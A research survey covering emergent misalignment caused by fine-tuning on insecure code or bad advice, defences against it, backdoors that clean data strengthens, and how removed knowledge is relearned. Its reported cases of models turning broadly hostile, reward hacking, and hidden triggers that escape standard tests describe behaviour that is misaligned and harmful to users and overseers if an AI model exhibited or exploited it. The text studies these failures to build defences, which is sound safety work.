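Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two versions each of GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, the largest with 671 billion weights. One version was trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one at completing 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after being betrayed. This comparison accounts for the damage that even harmless fine-tuning can do.

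GPT-4o showed the effect again, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the rest in neither. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more alignment, as the alignment paradox would predict, although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

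Their figures probably understate the problem for other kinds of data. Nadaf's model had only 14 billion weights and still gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after training on bad advice. Format may explain part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code without changing the content. Training on the code versions caused roughly half as much misalignment.

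The educational control also failed in one replication. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter model on code, the insecure versions gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions gave 4.5% to 8.0%. At the first training step, Nadaf did find the expected difference, with insecure code pushing the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than educational code. But a step on ordinary chats pushed it in the same direction at least as strongly, so most of the early movement in a model of this size seems to have little to do with whether the data is bad.

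Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment often appears only after a model has learned most of its task. They saved a copy of each model about every five steps and looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. One DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, just before its alignment fell sharply.

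This is good news for a company that fine-tunes a model carefully and tests it along the way, but an attacker has no reason to stop early. Stopping early also leaves a model that still writes insecure code, since that was the task in these runs. And it may hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

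### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model turns into a generally evil character. In their view, bad behaviour spreads to whatever resembles the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil their answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data led to more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07). This resembles the kernel account, except that the similarity is between internal states instead of gradients.

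The correlation is a little less impressive than it looks. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the layer that worked best. For the three advice datasets, though not for insecure code, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and those may simply leave more room for a bad answer.

The results of their other two tests are harder to explain with a simple persona account. When they told the original models to be evil, the answers got worse, but by amounts that had no consistent relation to distance (average correlation −0.08). Different datasets also did not always produce the same internal change. In the Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code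 direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly support Li and colleagues. They used the model's internal states on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal states on training and test questions in similar directions. But the scores also depended on other factors, including how thoroughly the model had learned the bad data and, to a lesser extent, how the base model answered the same question.

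Similarity helps predict where bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads to talk of enslaving humans instead of just more flawed code. The persona account explains that but predicts too uniform an effect. A model could well learn a bad character but express it mainly in situations like those in its training data. Li and colleagues' evidence counts against a single evil persona that every dataset activates. It doesn't contradict Nadaf's result, which comes from a model trained on advice, where the directions do tend to agree.

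### How far a model recovers

Good training data can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code, and after about 120 examples only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some did not fully return to their level before the insecure-code training.

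Rao and colleagues tested how stable such a recovery is by training Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

Rao and colleagues summarize this as rapid realignment largely disappearing. Their results show most clearly that the model lost its apparent immunity to further bad training, which is also how Nadaf reads them. The results give good reason to doubt that realignment lasts, but less reason to doubt that it happens at all. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their realigned GPT-4o could withstand a second round of fine-tuning on insecure code.

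Realigned models can also retain some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

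Editing the weights afterwards has worked less well than retraining. Nadaf tried three ways of cutting the persona out of a misaligned model's weights, and none removed the misalignment. After one edit, about 97% of the persona directions formed again in the part of the model the edit was meant to clear.

### What this means for developers and attackers

If a model's behaviour depends on a broad character, fine-tuning on a small dataset can have a wide effect. Researchers have measured this many times, at least in large models and with consistently bad data. An attacker could use it to make a hosted model harm its users. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocuous-looking data may get past a fine-tuning service's checks, though they did not test this on a real service. Someone who only wants answers about weapons gains little, since emergent misalignment barely changed how Rao and colleagues'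 model responded to harmful requests.

Evidence is mixed on whether careless datasets cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as poor answers to maths questions, and found less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on the most downvoted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers to the same questions also caused it, but less.

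Broad damage should be easier to notice than narrow damage, because a few dozen general questions can reveal it and the tester doesn't need to know what was in the training data. A model that had only learned to write insecure code would pass all of them. The toxic persona feature may even provide an early warning, since it became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. But no one in these studies compared how quickly testers find the two kinds of damage, and the advantage shrinks when bad data is mixed with good. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 20% insecure code. Its answers were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

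One direct comparison suggests that broad damage may also be easier to reverse than a narrow fault. Wang and colleagues' two realigned models both almost entirely stopped giving misaligned answers to general questions, but the one trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good data repaired the model's general character better than the specific fault. This helps a developer who still controls the model, but not one whose open-weight model someone has deliberately misaligned.

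## Keeping the effects of fine-tuning narrow

A developer who trains on imperfect data, or lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, wants the model to learn the task without its character getting worse. Repairing the model afterwards can leave some of the damage, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent it during training.

### Drift penalties and added safety data

A drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour:

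training loss = loss on the new data + λ × KL(new model, original model)

KL divergence measures how far apart two models' predictions are, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Suppose only two answers are possible. Raising one from 50% to 60% adds about 0.02 to the divergence, while raising it from 1% to 50% adds about 1.61, or 80 times as much. The penalty is therefore heaviest for raising the probability of answers that the original model assigned very low probability, whether or not they relate to safety.

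The developer can also mix safe examples into the training data, either picking them at random or looking for especially useful ones. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) score each candidate by how much worse misaligned models predict it than an aligned model does. They keep the highest-scoring examples but leave out refusals, because including them made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

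They compared these methods with two others that push the model towards bad behaviour during training and stop afterwards. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal states, and the other, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to be evil. The idea is that fitting bad data requires less change to the model's weights when the model is already being pushed towards bad behaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers in four fields (code, law, medicine and security). They then measured misalignment on general questions and how often the model gave bad answers in the trained field. The bad answers stand in for whatever a customer wants to teach, and measuring them matters because a method that stopped all learning would also prevent misalignment. They also tried three harmless tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, questions in Faroese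 (a language the model had probably seen little of), and school maths taught to a smaller model by reinforcement learning. The first two columns are averages over the four fields.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained field | Swapped arithmetic, hardest level | Maths after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
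| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| 5% random safety data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | Not tested |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 91.0% |

Selected safety data did best overall. It requires about 5% more training and a single round of scoring the candidates. The drift penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, although it did no harm on the Faroese questions. Using the "evil" direction worked very well except in reinforcement learning, where it left the maths model well below its starting accuracy of 66.3%. A fifth method, which penalizes changes to the model's internal states, barely reduced misalignment. Apart from the maths results, each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

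Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier comparison, from 2025. They tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B, training it on bad medical advice with about 300 safe examples available. Mixing in the safe examples did not prevent misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it hurt performance on the task. A drift penalty worked better than the more sophisticated methods.

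The amount of safety data can't explain the disagreement, because 5% of Kaczér and colleagues' training data is only about 270 examples. But Azarbal and colleagues computed the drift penalty on the safe examples instead of the task data, which leaves the model freer to change on the task itself. They also counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues counted only those below 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

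The subject of the safety data matters too. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right, and it became more likely to confirm wrong answers. Safe examples stopped it from confirming wrong answers to a kind of problem only when they were about that kind of problem. A small safety set should probably include examples close to the customer's subject.

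### Blocking chosen features

A drift penalty resists useful changes along with harmful ones. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalize only changes that seem to cause broad misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. From the features that changed most, they kept 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment. Pushing one of these features in the direction it had moved during fine-tuning made the original model misaligned, and pushing it the opposite way repaired the fine-tuned model.

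They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that the bad training strengthens, it is

max(0, new activity − original activity)²

A feature that rises from 1 to 3 adds 4 to the penalty, and one that falls adds nothing. For features that the bad training weakens, the subtraction is reversed, so only a fall adds to the penalty.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A more moderate penalty, tested on six other fields, reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1%. The best variant reduced misalignment by almost 98%. All the features in the main test came from financial advice, yet blocking them also worked for fields such as law and car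 maintenance. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, blocking features gave a better trade-off than drift penalties, inoculation prompts or steering.

Nadaf's persona experiment stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour as well as from spreading it to other tasks, which left doubt about whether a developer could block the spread alone. BLOCK-EM trained the model to give bad advice and blocked the spread while leaving most of the trained behaviour in place, which suggests that a developer can.

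However, misalignment gradually returned when training continued past one pass through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the blocked one didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model that had become misaligned again, they found new features in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and blocking both the old and new features kept the rate lower. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour in a different way, much as it did when Nadaf blocked the persona in the weight gradients. A developer who relies on this method should keep training short and test whether misalignment returns.

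### Inoculation prompts

*Inoculation Prompting* explains the method with a toy example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make the model speak it by default. A developer whose coding data contains cheating would likewise train with an instruction to cheat and leave it out when the model is deployed.

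The results of inoculation vary a good deal. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in models with 6.9 billion weights, with or without earlier pretraining on alignment. Kaczér and colleagues got only a modest reduction in a model with 7 billion weights, but a larger one in a model with 32 billion. Suppressing a bad behavior also doesn't always produce the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

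A more basic problem is that the model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when the prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant". The models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts too, including one that asked for a direct, honest assistant. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes it claim to be Hitler, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character. The claim mostly disappeared without that prompt, but the model made it nearly every time the prompt was present, and often when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

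Training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and about 22% of the time if another model had written them.

Riché and Warncke (2026) warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that training with a fixed prompt can tie any trait to that prompt, including wanted ones, so that the trait does not appear without it. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the change of prompt between training and testing. Varying the wording of the prompt reduced this effect.

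Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace both problems to using the same prompt on every example, which gives the model no evidence of how to behave without it. They instead paired clearly safe examples with varied ordinary prompts, including some that told the model not to show the unwanted trait. Safe examples made up 5% of the data, and it was enough to repeat them until they filled a quarter of the training. Across five set-ups, the trait then appeared under unrelated or similar-looking prompts no more often than in a model trained only on safe data.

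Sorting bad examples as safe brought the trait back, but sorting safe examples as bad did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest tying the trait to a password, which a hosted service could block.

### Inoculation adapters

Inoculation prompts also depend on the model being able and willing to do what they ask. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter:

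1. They train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. They attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

One test aimed to teach a model French from data in which every answer was also in a cipher it did not know, without teaching it the cipher. An inoculation prompt can't elicit a skill the model lacks, and it did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but the adapter did. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect in any set-up, so the benefit depends on what the trained adapter has learned.

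Across nine set-ups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompts but kept less of the wanted ones. In three tests for hidden triggers, the basic version added no triggers that the researchers could detect, while inoculation prompts added several strong ones. Two variants that learn when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed unwanted traits less and added some triggers. Results differed so much between set-ups that the average size of the advantage is uncertain. Three of the nine set-ups were also chosen because inoculation prompts were likely to work poorly on them.

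### Changing what fine-tuning will spread

The methods described so far act during fine-tuning. In a small proof of concept from 2026, an independent researcher instead changed the model beforehand, so that later fine-tuning would have different side effects.

The researcher first created an unexpected coupling between a love of owls and an adapter that made Qwen2.5-3B write in capitals. The researcher froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights beneath it on about a thousand ordinary prompts. The model learned to express a love of owls in its answers when the adapter was attached and to answer normally when it was detached. The researcher then removed the adapter, and the model behaved normally.

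But other ways of getting the model to write in capitals now made the owls appear too. These included a newly trained adapter, a steering vector, a few worked examples and an answer that began in capitals. An instruction in the system prompt to write in capitals had much less effect, perhaps because the model then writes in capitals while keeping its usual assistant persona.

The researcher next coupled owls to bad financial advice in Qwen2.5-7B. After new fine-tuning on such advice, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. After fine-tuning on two other sets of bad advice, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The coupling must therefore be partly to something the datasets share, as the persona account of emergent misalignment would predict.

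If a developer can add a coupling this way, they may also be able to remove one. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice and froze it, then trained the model's underlying weights to reproduce the original model's answers to unrelated prompts, with and without the adapter attached. When the adapter was attached, this required the weights to cancel its effects outside medicine. The table compares the effects of fine-tuning on bad advice before and after the five rounds.

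| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment, before | Broad misalignment, after | Bad advice in the field, before | Bad advice in the field, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show that the benefit extends beyond medical data, the only kind used in the five rounds. When the model was fine-tuned on bad financial or sports advice, it learned the advice as well as before, but the lesson spread only about half as far. So a developer can change how far a bad lesson spreads without changing how well the model learns it.

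This is a first step towards altering good and bad generalization separately. The researcher still needs to test whether good training spreads as widely as it did before. They also didn't report whether the model lost other abilities, or whether longer fine-tuning would restore the coupling.

A reader of the work proposed a one-way coupling, in which learning to cheat on tasks would make a model more benevolent without the reverse being true. Training that accidentally taught a model to cheat would then trigger its own correction. The simple kernel account rules out one-way couplings because its couplings are symmetric. The frozen-adapter method might allow one, since it teaches the model what to do in a particular internal state, and loving owls need not put a model into the state of writing in capitals. Nobody has reported testing the reverse direction. Developers could also couple harmful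 fine-tuning to a loss of ability, which is the idea behind models built to fail under such training.

### Narrow damage that general tests miss

Keeping the damage from fine-tuning narrow makes it harder to find. In Kaczér and colleagues' medical test, selected safety data cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.5%. The model still gave bad medical answers 52% of the time, but a service that tested it only on general questions would approve it.

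Dubiński and colleagues show that such a model can appear aligned on standard tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions and matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the complaint was about a road trip.

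When Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's mixed training data from 20% to 90%, its answers to standard questions still looked almost entirely aligned. The rate of misaligned answers to prompts that resembled a coding task rose only slightly, to 25%. Training on the control data, in which users ask for insecure code to teach a class, can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar classroom explanation, though GPT-4o models rarely did.

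The objection is a better reason to change the tests than to let damage spread, because broad misalignment harms users even while it serves as a warning. Dubiński and colleagues also note that these methods often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the trigger is present. A developer who has the training data can write test questions about its subject and in its format, which would have caught the recipe model. It is harder to test for triggers that nobody would guess, such as an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

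### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clean data can hide a problem, and it can also make one worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that clean data can turn weak poison into a working backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

The poisoned data consisted of examples of reward hacking, each with an inoculation prompt. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was the model's own clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate under an ordinary prompt was 4.5%, so a standard test would not have detected the misalignment.

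A harmless version of the experiment shows a larger effect. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained on those lists never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the original lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

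Their explanation is that in the poison, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, and the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation because the task is absent. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

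*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%.

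Results on real data roughly followed this pattern. In the reward-hacking test, the rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean answers and 6.0% when maths problems replaced them. The general safety data that Kaczér and colleagues mix in should therefore carry less risk than data that closely matches the customer's. This complicates Azarbal and colleagues' finding that closely related safety data protects best. It also means the contrast Dymkiewicz and colleagues use to confine a trait to its inoculation prompt could make that prompt a stronger trigger, though they found that pairing some safe answers with the prompt weakens the trigger.

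Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small models and with poisoned data they had made themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. Their finding still undermines a common way of checking data. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset alone and finds no effect can't conclude that the dataset is safe to mix with others. The final model also needs testing, with any distinctive prompt or format that appears in only part of the data.

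### Why the weights' holder can ignore these methods

A hosted service can apply nearly all of these methods without the customer's cooperation, because it runs the training and keeps the weights. It can also block a known trigger before it reaches the model.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without these defences. Having used the defences in earlier training may not help either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that after training with a drift penalty, a little more training without it was enough for misalignment to spread.

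The model whose couplings the independent researcher weakened is a partial exception, because the change is in the weights, so every copy would have it. The change might protect a company that downloads the model and fine-tunes it on careless data. It would do little against someone who wants a particular harmful behaviour, since the model still learned to give bad financial advice more than 90% of the time.

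## Removing dangerous knowledge so that it stays removed

Someone who has downloaded a model can skip every defence that works during fine-tuning, but can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. To give that protection, removal has to generalize to every wording and use of the knowledge, so that the model fails in Swahili as well as in English, and on multiple-choice tests as well as open questions. But relearning must not generalize from some of the removed facts to the others, or an attacker could recover all of them by teaching the model only a few.

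### Reaching every wording

Unlearning looks more effective than it is when researchers test each fact with only one question. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested models on little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. They reworded each question 15 times and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. After unlearning, this raised the measured share of remembered facts by up to 43% compared with asking a single question.

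Unlearning may also stop a model from using a fact in one way but not in another. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that training a model to make the right answer less likely stopped it from producing that answer, but not from picking it out of a list. Disrupting the internal states that lead to the answer prevented both.

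Removal can affect the wrong facts. Sondej and Yang computed the weight change that makes Llama-3.2-1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", and compared it with the changes for other statements. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.54 for the original fact in German, 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese. Unlearning the fact in English would therefore damage a different English fact more than the same fact in another language. A developer needs the opposite, though this result covers only one fact in one small model.

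### Testing facts that the attacker doesn't supply

An attacker who already has all the weapons facts doesn't need to get them from the model. The danger is that someone with a few of them can use those to recover the rest. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this into a test. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Their measure is

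recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning / original model's accuracy on them after the same fine-tuning

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The held-out answers were not in the fine-tuning data and could not be worked out from it. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model that had never seen them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out questions right, not much more than the 25% expected from guessing. When an unlearned model does much better than that, the answers must have been in its weights all along. Unlearning had apparently trained the model not to use such facts in general, and fine-tuning on some of them reversed this for all of them.

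Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard for removal. A model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights would not be predictably different had the year been 1949.

The 88% overstates the recovery a little, because guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. A low rate would also prove less than a high one, because a method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model instead of removing it. The test works only for independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

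Facts that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning were easier to remove. For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. Experiments on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

### Sentence form as a route back

If relearning some facts restores others, the two groups must share something inside the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) points to the form of the sentence rather than the topic. The researchers took a model that knew 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten. They then tried to restore the ten authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about different authors' full names,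 in the same form as the forgotten questions.

The questions about the same authors restored less than the similarly worded questions about strangers, even though they often contained the forgotten names. After 50 steps of unlearning by one common method, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while the questions about strangers brought the names back within a few steps.

The forgotten answers all began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed this phrase more strongly than the names that followed it. Fine-tuning on the phrase with other names restored it, and the forgotten names then reappeared. The gradients of the similarly worded questions were also much closer to those of the forgotten ones, which supports this explanation. In the kernel account, this closeness couples two training examples.

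Their remedy is to paraphrase the facts in many ways before unlearning them, so the model can't satisfy the training by suppressing one phrase. With 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, the names no longer came back. The model also remembered more of the facts it was supposed to keep, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Here the two demands support each other, because unlearning that covers more wordings is also harder to reverse.

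Invented biographies in a fixed format make sentence form unusually likely to matter. But Yoon and colleagues also reran an earlier benchmark on real knowledge, with the same number of training steps for every dataset. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter, training it on "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much of that knowledge as training it on text about Harry Potter. A fine-tuning service that screens customers' data by topic would let through both the filler and the similarly worded questions.

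### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang offer a broader explanation, and sentence form could be one case of it. They made models unlearn in 50 separate runs, then attacked each model with the same fine-tuning, using facts that weren't in the test. During unlearning, they tracked the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, on material it was supposed to keep. What the model unlearned before this loss rose by 0.1% (for example, from 2.500 to 2.5025) stayed unlearned after the attack, but the attack could usually reverse what the model unlearned later.

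They argue that most unlearning damages general representations that many harmless facts share, such as the concept of a capital city. The model then fails on the unwanted fact, but an attacker can repair the damage with any related text. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% drop on retained material, which would explain why almost all the removed knowledge came back. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest that worked in their runs, so it may not hold in other settings.

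Their algorithm, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to leave the shared representations alone. It works on the MLPs, the modules in each layer that store much of a model's factual knowledge. When a model trains on a token, each MLP receives an activation (its input from earlier layers) and a gradient (a signal from later layers about how its output should change). Multiplying the two gives the change in its weights. CIR cleans both before multiplying them:

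1. Run the unwanted facts through the model and record the activations and gradients at each MLP.
2. Find what these have in common by computing their mean and their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Sondej and Yang used 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
3. Run the facts through again, and subtract from every activation and gradient the part that lies along the mean and these components.
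4. Multiply the cleaned activations and gradients to get the weight change, and apply it. If desired, also train on some text that the model should keep.
5. After each pass through the facts, recompute the components, because they drift. Stop when the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%.

For an activation *a*, with **m** the direction of the mean and **p**ᵢ the components, the subtraction is

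*a′* = *a* − (*a* · **m**) **m**

*a*(clean) = *a′* − Σᵢ (*a′* · **p**ᵢ) **p**ᵢ

The training signal in these runs pushes each MLP's output away from the direction it originally had for the unwanted fact.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose the activation is (5, 1, 0) for the French capital and (5, 0, 1) for the Spanish one, where the first number represents capitals in general, and their gradients are the same. Ordinary unlearning of the French fact changes the weights along (5, 1, 0), which damages the Spanish fact 96% as much. If an attacker then trains on the Spanish fact until it is fully repaired, about 92% of the damage to the French fact is repaired too. CIR removes the shared first number and changes the weights only along (0, 1, 0). This leaves the Spanish fact unharmed, and training on it can't reverse the change because the second number in (5, 0, 1) is zero.

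Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and cyber attacks. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 100 passes of fine-tuning on other facts from the same field. After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the next best method in biology and 30 times in computer security. The ratios are large partly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy, even though they were allowed to raise the loss by 3%. When CIR was used without any training on text to be kept, accuracy after the attack was still 51% in biology and 41% in computer security, compared with 25% for guessing.

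Some of what the attack regained may not be knowledge. The longest option was correct for 52% of the computer security questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest, so the model may just have become better at guessing.

CIR has been tried on only a few hundred facts, and it relies on the target's representations being rare in ordinary text. Representations specific to a fact are rare, so they remain when CIR subtracts the common ones. Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind a tendency such as deceptiveness are often common, so CIR would subtract them too.

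### Training an answer of "No idea"

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, looks at first like the kind of suppression that Deeb and Roger found so easy to reverse. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts, and to keep its original predictions on other questions. The difference is in how it measures the distance from those targets. The usual measure, KL divergence, pushes hardest when the model finds the target answer very unlikely, as it does at the start. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which pushes gently at first. If *q* is the probability of the target token, the strength of the push is

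KL divergence: 2(1 − *q*)

Jensen–Shannon divergence: *q*(1 − *q*) log((1 + *q*)/*q*)

At *q* = 0.001, the first is about 290 times as large as the second. A violent start to training does damage to the model that later training doesn't repair.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions from five historical topics. A fact counts as known if the model answers any version of its question correctly. The original model scored 76%. Answer quality is the model's win rate against the original, so 0.5 means no change.

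| Method | Answer quality | Known after unlearning | Known after fine-tuning on unrelated data | Known after fine-tuning on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.22 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 0.36 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 0.37 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
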